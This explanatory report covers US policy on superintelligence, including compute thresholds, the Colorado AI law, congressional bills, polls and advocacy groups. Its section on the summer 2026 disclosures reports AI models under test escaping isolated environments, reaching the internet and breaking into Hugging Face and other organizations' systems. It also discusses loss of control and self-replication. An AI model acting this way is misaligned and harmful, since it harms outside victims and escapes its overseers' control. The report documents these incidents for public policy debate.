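# Superintelligence in US policy: what advocates want, what lawmakers have proposed and what has become law

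## What is superintelligence, and how does planning for it differ from regulating AI?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is artificial intelligence that substantially exceeds human cognitive ability across most or all domains. As of early December 2026 nobody has built it, but American advocacy groups, members of Congress, state legislators and federal officials have been planning for it since 2025. Their bills, orders and statutes exist alongside a larger body of rules for the AI that people already use. The two kinds of rules use much the same vocabulary but differ in what triggers them, whom they bind and when they apply.

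### From AI models to superintelligence

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an AI model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure, called an architecture. During training, developers expose the model to data and adjust the numbers. Claude, made by the company Anthropic, is a model, and the app people use to chat with Claude is a product built around it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models in this category change as better ones are released. Anthropic's 2023 models were frontier models when they came out but no longer are.

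Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the ability of the median person. Such a system could do an ordinary office job, and then a quite different one, about as well as an average employee. The legal publication Lawfare defines AGI in more economic terms, as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. Current models already outperform people at many tasks but lack generality, so the first AGI will be superhuman in many ways.

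Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field people care about. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain. To meet their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. A system that only matched experts in every field would not qualify, but it would still be very disruptive. The DeepMind definition suits a research report, but a regulator would struggle to test whether a given model met it, and legal texts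 use other thresholds. Since 29 September 2026, the executive branch under President Trump has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, including present-day chatbots.

### Recursive self-improvement and loss of control

Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train more capable AI systems with little human involvement, and the new systems then do the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, some companies use the phrase for any contribution by AI to model improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. The same report says Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level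 prompt. People still supervised this work, so it was not yet fully autonomous.

The loop matters because it could make AI capability grow faster than exponentially. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If more capable AI also speeds up the research that produces the next AI, that rate can itself rise. In the simplest such model, growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues treat this hyperbolic growth as possible in principle, but they call it a strong assumption to sustain, since shortages and other frictions normally slow such growth into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow down in this way.

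Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it in nearly the same words. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, adopted by *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". These definitions differ enough to cause misunderstandings. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the term technically covers both a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails and a system that has permanently copied itself beyond everyone's reach. That paper describes a three-band scale from the evaluator Apollo Research: "deviation" for harm too small to have national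 consequences, "bounded" loss for severe damage that people could still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss for permanent loss of control.

Evidence for the upper end is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible. It still recommended continuing to monitor the abilities that would make them possible, because models are becoming more autonomous.

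### Training compute as a legal trigger

Laws about frontier models usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is a total, unlike a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 530,000 A100s for a week, or about 10,000 for a year, to reach 10^26 operations. In practice it would need somewhat more, since no training run uses its chips at their full rated speed.

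A compute threshold imposes legal duties on AI developers whose models are trained with more than a set number of computing operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later drafters have kept the number. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

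The main advantage of compute thresholds is that they can be applied early. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, so a regulator can be told about a model before it exists. Capability tests require a finished model, and users can be counted only after release. Compute is also easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly concludes that the measure is easy to apply early but identifies dangerous systems imperfectly.

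Lawmakers care about risk, but compute is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore advises against feeding compute figures directly into high-stakes decisions. The link between compute and capability also weakens over time. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to six every year. At those rates, performance that once took 10^26 operations would, three years later, take under 4 × 10^24 at the slower rate and under 5 × 10^23 at the faster, both below even the European threshold.

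Work after the main training run further weakens the link. Heim and Koessler report that such work could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while typically using about 1% as much compute as the main run. Because that share is small, they recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the main run. The advice holds only if the share stays small, and the EU's text counts the later stages too. Newer models also do not always need more training compute than older ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of why OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

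Thresholds can still be useful. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use them as a first filter for deciding where to look, with closer evaluation used to decide what a developer must then do. It is less clear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they allow ever smaller firms to cross it.

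### Present uses and future capabilities

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is the clearest American example of a law regulating existing AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. It applies to technology that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that materially influences a decision about a person. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

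Suppose a landlord uses software that scores rental applicants. From 1 January 2027, the landlord must tell applicants about the software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the landlord turns someone down and the score played a real part, the landlord has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and request a human review, which the landlord must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and may not simply default to the software's output. The software's vendor must give the landlord documentation of the tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

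*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the Colorado law covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small organizations. The law also applies regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. The National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* calls this a "downstream" approach, as opposed to the "upstream" laws that some states have passed for developers of frontier models. A landlord can fall under the Colorado law for using a crude statistical score, but even the most capable model in the world is not covered unless someone uses it for one of the listed kinds of decisions.

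Planning for superintelligence deals with systems that do not exist yet. Section 1535 of the defense policy law for fiscal 2026, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), sets up a committee of senior Pentagon officials. Its first task is to develop a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. A rule about a future capability needs a stand-in for it, such as a compute threshold, a test result or an official forecast. If the rule binds companies, it applies to the few that could plausibly build the system, and it has to take effect before they train or release it. Colorado can leave most of its work until after a complaint because a landlord can reconsider a rejected applicant, but nobody would be able to reverse a strict loss of control. Frontier-model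 laws fall between the two approaches because they govern existing models to guard against catastrophes that have not happened.

A deeper difference may be whether people can understand the system well enough to oversee it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. Rost tests this assumption on an imagined superintelligence with limited public authority, using six criteria such as accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the system, and finds structural failures on four. This case is narrower than AI regulation in general because the machine holds power over people. But Colorado's human review depends on a similar assumption, that a trained person with the right documents can tell when the software is wrong. That assumption is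 reasonable for software that scores tenants, but it is in doubt for a system that outthinks whole research fields.

### Four stances

American policy toward superintelligence takes four broad stances.

- Study and prepare: officials forecast what is coming and make plans for it without restricting developers, which is the approach of section 1535.
- Test and license: developers must put their most capable models through examination, and in the stricter versions they need the government's permission before they train or release them.
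- Prohibit: the law forbids anyone to build superintelligence, either permanently or until certain conditions hold.
- Encourage: the government treats superintelligence as a prize and helps American companies to reach it first.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 combines prohibition with licensing. It would ban superintelligence and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), create a federal department whose approval developers would need before publicly deploying other advanced AI. The same week, President Trump argued for encouraging superintelligence, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, can accompany either licensing or prohibition.

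### Which texts bind whom

News coverage often runs laws, orders and proposals together. Their legal force differs a great deal.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature, normally with the signature of the president or governor | Whomever the text names: companies, agencies or both |
| Executive order | The president alone | Federal agencies, within powers the president already has |
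| Voluntary accord | Companies, often together with a government | Nobody in law, unless the parties also sign a contract |
| Introduced bill | One or more members of a legislature | Nobody, unless it becomes a statute |
| Discussion draft | A legislator or committee seeking comments | Nobody; it is not yet a bill |

Even a statute may impose no duties on AI companies. Section 1535 is fully in force, but it imposes duties only on the Defense Department, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Colorado's statute binds businesses, but its enforcement is on hold. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and that a court order in the case also covers the law that replaced it. The attorney general will not pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or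 in the 14 days after. In late October, xAI's deadline for making that request had not begun to run because the state had not finished writing its rules.

Executive orders affect companies indirectly. President Biden's reporting rule could bind developers because it relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, and it lasted only until the next president revoked it. An order can also direct government lawyers to go to court. The Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as the kind of challenge envisioned in President Trump's Executive Order 14365.

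A company that abandons a voluntary accord risks only damage to its reputation. Casar complained, according to Roll Call, that firms base such commitments on their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

A bill has no legal force until it is enacted, but its content can become law through other legislation. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) records a proposal of 31 July 2025 to make the Pentagon set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Less than five months later, Congress created a similar committee through section 1535, called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". Bills whose content isn't enacted either way expire at the end of the Congress in which they were introduced. Those still pending in December 2026 will expire in early January 2027, and sponsors who want to try again will have to reintroduce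 them.

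## How did superintelligence become a subject for Congress?

Congress took up superintelligence slowly at first, then quickly in the second half of 2026. In 2024 a group of senators proposed federal review of the most powerful models without mentioning superintelligence. The first bills to mention it came in 2025. More members took up AI safety in September 2026, usually citing incidents that summer in which AI models under test broke into other companies' systems. Public worry about AI had been high since at least 2023 and barely changed during 2026, so it does not explain the timing.

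### The pause letter and S. 5616

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause. No major laboratory paused, and Congress did not try to force a pause.

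According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, arguing for a slowdown was close to taboo in the tech industry at the time. But in a survey of 1,001 Americans that Vox reported, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned the survey, which was published that August.

The senators who first tried to legislate on catastrophic AI risk focused on the danger that somebody would use a model to build a weapon, a narrower concern than runaway AI. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced their bill, S. 5616 of the 118th Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on 19 December 2024. He was joined by another Republican, Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King. The bill went to the Commerce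 Committee but advanced no further because that Congress ended 15 days later.

S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, that people in the United States could use, and that were either general-purpose or built for work in fields such as biology and cyber operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The evaluation would have measured how much more able a person was to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with the model than without it.

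The office could then take up to 90 days to review the results. If it judged the safeguards too weak, it could forbid the release, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. Owners of data centers capable of at least 10^20 operations per second would also have had to report them. At full capacity, a data center at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

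The bill gave the office strong powers for a narrow purpose. It barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond the five listed kinds of threat, and it does not contain the terms AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The closest provision was for a recurring study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", the first due within three years.

### Bills that named AGI and superintelligence

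Superintelligence became a subject for Congress in 2025. A Senate bill of 31 July proposed a Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), treating AGI as something for military planners to prepare for. On 29 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence and would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. An earlier bill, S. 5616, would have forbidden its review office to require tests for loss of control.

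It is hard to trace this turn to one event. The pause letter was more than two years old by then. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a prohibition, came out in October 2025, after both bills. It preceded December's defense act, but the July bill had already proposed a committee similar to the one in the act. AI companies had become more open about what they were trying to build, and Meta announced a division called Superintelligence Labs a month before the Pentagon bill, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a link.

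### Mythos and the summer disclosures

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Mythos, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cyberattacks were one of the five threats in S. 5616, and Mythos made them an immediate concern. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 269-page draft that covered research funding, teacher training and school curricula as well as safety rules for the largest models. Work on a draft that long probably began before April, so Mythos can be only part of the reason for it.

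The disclosures that lawmakers cite most often began in late July. According to MeriTalk (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during evaluations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave the model internet access.

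None of these models was superintelligent, and the incidents would probably count as "deviation", the mildest band on Apollo Research's three-band scale. But they changed the argument in Congress. Before them, members who worried about loss of control had mostly forecasts and laboratory experiments to cite. Now they could cite attacks on real victims that nobody had told the models to carry out. According to a letter from House members described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, OpenAI did not learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face until about a week afterwards.

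The incidents also exposed a weakness in the 2024 approach. The main tool in S. 5616 was a review before release, and the power to block a model applied only to its release. That is too late if the model does damage while the developer is still testing it. The bill also included standards for cybersecurity and for reducing risks during training, which might have helped.

### September 2026

On 3 September Senator Sanders announced the bill to ban superintelligence, with Casar as its House sponsor. His office cited the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents as reasons for the bill, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

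Others in Congress drew more modest conclusions from the same events. Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a planned Senate subcommittee investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, he asked 16 questions and called the company's conduct "reckless". On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House called the incidents "warning shots" and asked the leaders of both parties to bring AI safety legislation forward. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that their evidence included an independent review of 26 August, which found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack. The members asked for more oversight, security and transparency, but not for a ban.

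These lawmakers gave the incidents as their reason for acting in writing, which is about as direct as political evidence gets. But a stated reason may not be the full one, since members often have a policy in mind before an event lets them argue for it. Obernolte and Trahan, who both signed the letter, had published safety provisions in June, before the first disclosure. For them, the incidents made an existing project more urgent and may also have changed its content. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act, which now contains the June provisions.

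Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September also had some effect, though accounts of it differ. He left with a warning that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LaCasse, citing Semafor, writes that the resignation largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. But the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), says only that the warning jolted some lawmakers into paying attention, and describes the bill as already in the works. The resignation probably added urgency to negotiations already under way.

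Gold's sources thought that bill was the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027. More members were talking about AI that escapes human control, but Cruz still described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which is close to the scope of S. 5616 almost two years earlier.

The incidents did not change Republican leaders' minds. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. President Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also called the fears a "hoax", according to FedScoop. Johnson then canceled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted through the elections. In July, the House Science Committee had approved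 11 bills drawn from the Great American AI Act, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

### What the polls explain

People most often quote two national polls from late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as worded in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

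In the other poll, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned" that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Together they make up the 73% in the headlines. Another 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% "not concerned at all". Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

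Both polls followed the summer disclosures, but they weren't necessarily a reaction to them. The best test is a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum 2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of adults said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 53% in September, so the incidents had no visible effect on this measure, whatever their effect in Congress.

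Polls about the pace of AI development have had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February, before Mythos, and YouGov (2026) reports a figure from May.

| When | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published August 2023 | Vox | 72% wanted to slow AI development |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 63% said "too quickly" |
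| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | 71% said too fast |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow (AP-NORC) | 64% said "too fast" |

The pollsters used different questions and samples, so small differences between their results mean little. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 75% said "too quickly", higher than the AP-NORC result seven months later. On a separate Pew question, 50% of people in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, a difference within the margin of error (Pew Research Center, 2026).

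Most Americans were uneasy about AI well before Congress became active, and stayed about as uneasy afterwards, but they may have come to care more about it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. By September Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was saying that voters in his district consistently raised AI as one of their top issues, if not the top one. That is only his impression, and he wanted a new committee on AI.

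The polls also show less support for a ban than the 73% figure suggests. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Given four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few would stop AI completely and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

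Support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is worded. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organized the pause letter, found just under two-thirds of adults in favor of an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That is about twice the share that chose "stop" from Quinnipiac's list. Many people seem willing to support a pause when a pollster proposes one, but prefer a milder option if they are given one.

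### The midterms and the data center problem

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority reported that AI and data centers had strongly influenced how they voted, and they write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

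The exit polls are weak evidence for a mandate on superintelligence. NBC's finding combines AI with data centers, which people oppose mainly for local reasons. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and Birnbaum reports that their main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise. Voters could have all of these objections without ever having thought about superintelligence.

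CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) separates the two subjects somewhat better. Its exit poll found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Voters who thought AI does more harm than good tended to oppose a data center nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But "more harm than good" covers lost jobs and worse schools as well as loss of control.

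Voters also readily call an issue a major factor. In CBS News's (2026) election-night results, roughly nine in ten said this of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. Voters most often picked the economy as their single most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. The AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, reported in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), found the same two concerns at the top. In explaining how Democrats had won, CBS News (2026) pointed to the economy and disapproval of Trump and did not mention AI.

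The elections mattered for superintelligence policy mostly because they changed who will run the committees, whether or not voters were thinking about AI. Republican leaders had resisted new rules, and from January they will no longer control what reaches the floor.

### The caucus and the next Congress

On 19 November, three House members started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus: Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) describes it as the first in Congress to focus specifically on AI safety and security risks. The caucus began with 29 members, counting the co-chairs. Eight are Republicans, and six are among the ten signers of the September letter.

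The founders cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as evidence that Congress needed to understand these risks better. They plan to endorse bipartisan bills, write new ones and arrange briefings for members when something goes wrong at an AI company. They list catastrophic misuse and loss of control over advanced systems among the dangers, but do not mention superintelligence by name. Whitesides rejected the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether", although Casar, the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban, is a founding member.

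A caucus is an informal group that cannot subpoena a company or send a bill to the floor. Foster and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have pushed for a select committee on AI, which would have subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled it out as of October. But in November, Semafor reported that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said where he stands.

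Members of Congress have several bills and drafts in circulation but no consensus on which ideas could become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026). Nat Purser, whose organization supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that federal rules looked more likely than a year before. She said this was because the public had become more engaged and several states had begun passing their own AI laws, which puts pressure on Congress to act.

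## Who is pressing for action, and what do they want?

Members of Congress are hearing about advanced AI from advocacy groups, the companies that build it and those companies' employees. Some groups want to ban superintelligence by law, and others want officials to study it, test for it and prepare for it. Several company leaders say they want to slow AI development but not stop it. Critics on the right and left suspect those leaders of asking for rules that suit their own businesses.

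### Groups that want a prohibition

The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

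Because both conditions must hold, the ban would continue if scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public still objected. The sentence doesn't specify which government would impose the ban, who would decide that scientists agree, or how to measure buy-in. The definition of superintelligence also varies. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), it is AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the wording in the statement's introduction is "essentially all". A ban that used the press release's definition would apply sooner.

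Members of the public can sign, so the total mostly measures how far the campaign has spread. The AI Safety Newsletter reported an early count of over 50,000, and the statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signers are an unusual mix that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the evangelical leader Walter Kim.

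The signatories do not all interpret the sentence the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed it but said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since the other 95% would include anyone who wanted only some regulation or had no opinion.

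In March 2026 the institute helped assemble a wider coalition. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* describes a declaration of 34 principles whose backers include Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the progressive group Public Citizen. The section on human control, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace's *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the prohibition and its two conditions. It also says that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that developers must not design AI to replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. The signers also want labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. A union may find it easier to back a ban on superintelligence when it appears alongside demands about products its members already use.

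The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the same demand, based on a more pessimistic forecast. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The institute has drafted an international agreement to prevent that.

ControlAI, another campaign group, also wants a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, after the summer's cyberattacks, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The group also collects legislators' signatures on a short text. In Canada, members of Parliament have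 signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, asking their government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Signing is easy, and it puts a legislator's position on record before there is a bill to vote on.

Irreplaceable, a new group, asks for more than any of these. In early December 2026 it launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, AP reports. Such a freeze would stop the next version of an ordinary chatbot as well as superintelligence. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good laws.

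Irreplaceable sums up its goals as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The first two are about who decides how to use AI and who profits from it, and only the third is about AI that threatens human existence. According to its *Our Plan*, the group will start from anger over data centers, electric bills, layoffs and the effects on children. It wants to build a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and win federal legislation in 2029, so that binding rules exist by 1 January 2030.

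This approach could attract people who would never join a campaign about extinction. But someone who joins over electric bills may leave once the bills come down. The schedule is also slow for the danger it addresses, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to build its own successors may arrive soon.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, do not believe people can prevent superintelligence but think they could delay it until 2040 by slowing research.

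### Preparation, testing and the work of getting a clause into law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network mostly want the federal government to understand advanced AI and put safeguards around it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has the narrower aim of requiring audits of every frontier developer. Some advocates of safeguards have also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, including Mark Beall, who leads government affairs at the AI Policy Network.

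A group that wants its idea in a statute usually starts by briefing the staff of lawmakers on the relevant committee. If an office is interested, the group may offer draft wording, and once a bill exists it can endorse the bill publicly and bring in allies. It then has to protect the clause until the final vote, which is especially important for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. The House and Senate write separate versions, and negotiators merge them in a process called conference. They can drop a clause found in only one version without holding a recorded vote.

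ARI has published its own account of this work on the NDAA for fiscal 2026. It picks out five provisions on AI and claims a part in three of them:

- On section 1513, about security standards for AI systems that the Pentagon buys, ARI says it "directly advocated" for the provision.
- On section 1533, about assessing the Pentagon's AI models, it says it helped the provision survive conference.
- On section 1535, which created the AI Futures Steering Committee, it says it helped to shape both the House and the Senate versions. The final text combines ideas from section 235 of the House bill and section 1626 of the Senate bill.

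ARI supports the other two provisions but does not claim credit for them. That makes its account somewhat more believable, but it is still a lobbying group's description of its own success. ARI does not name the members or staff it worked with or show any wording it supplied, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clauses it claims credit for would have passed without it.

The example also shows why groups that want preparation have gotten results sooner than groups that want a ban. Section 1535 puts no duties on AI companies, and it fits naturally into the defense bill that Congress passes every year. No equally convenient bill exists for a ban on superintelligence.

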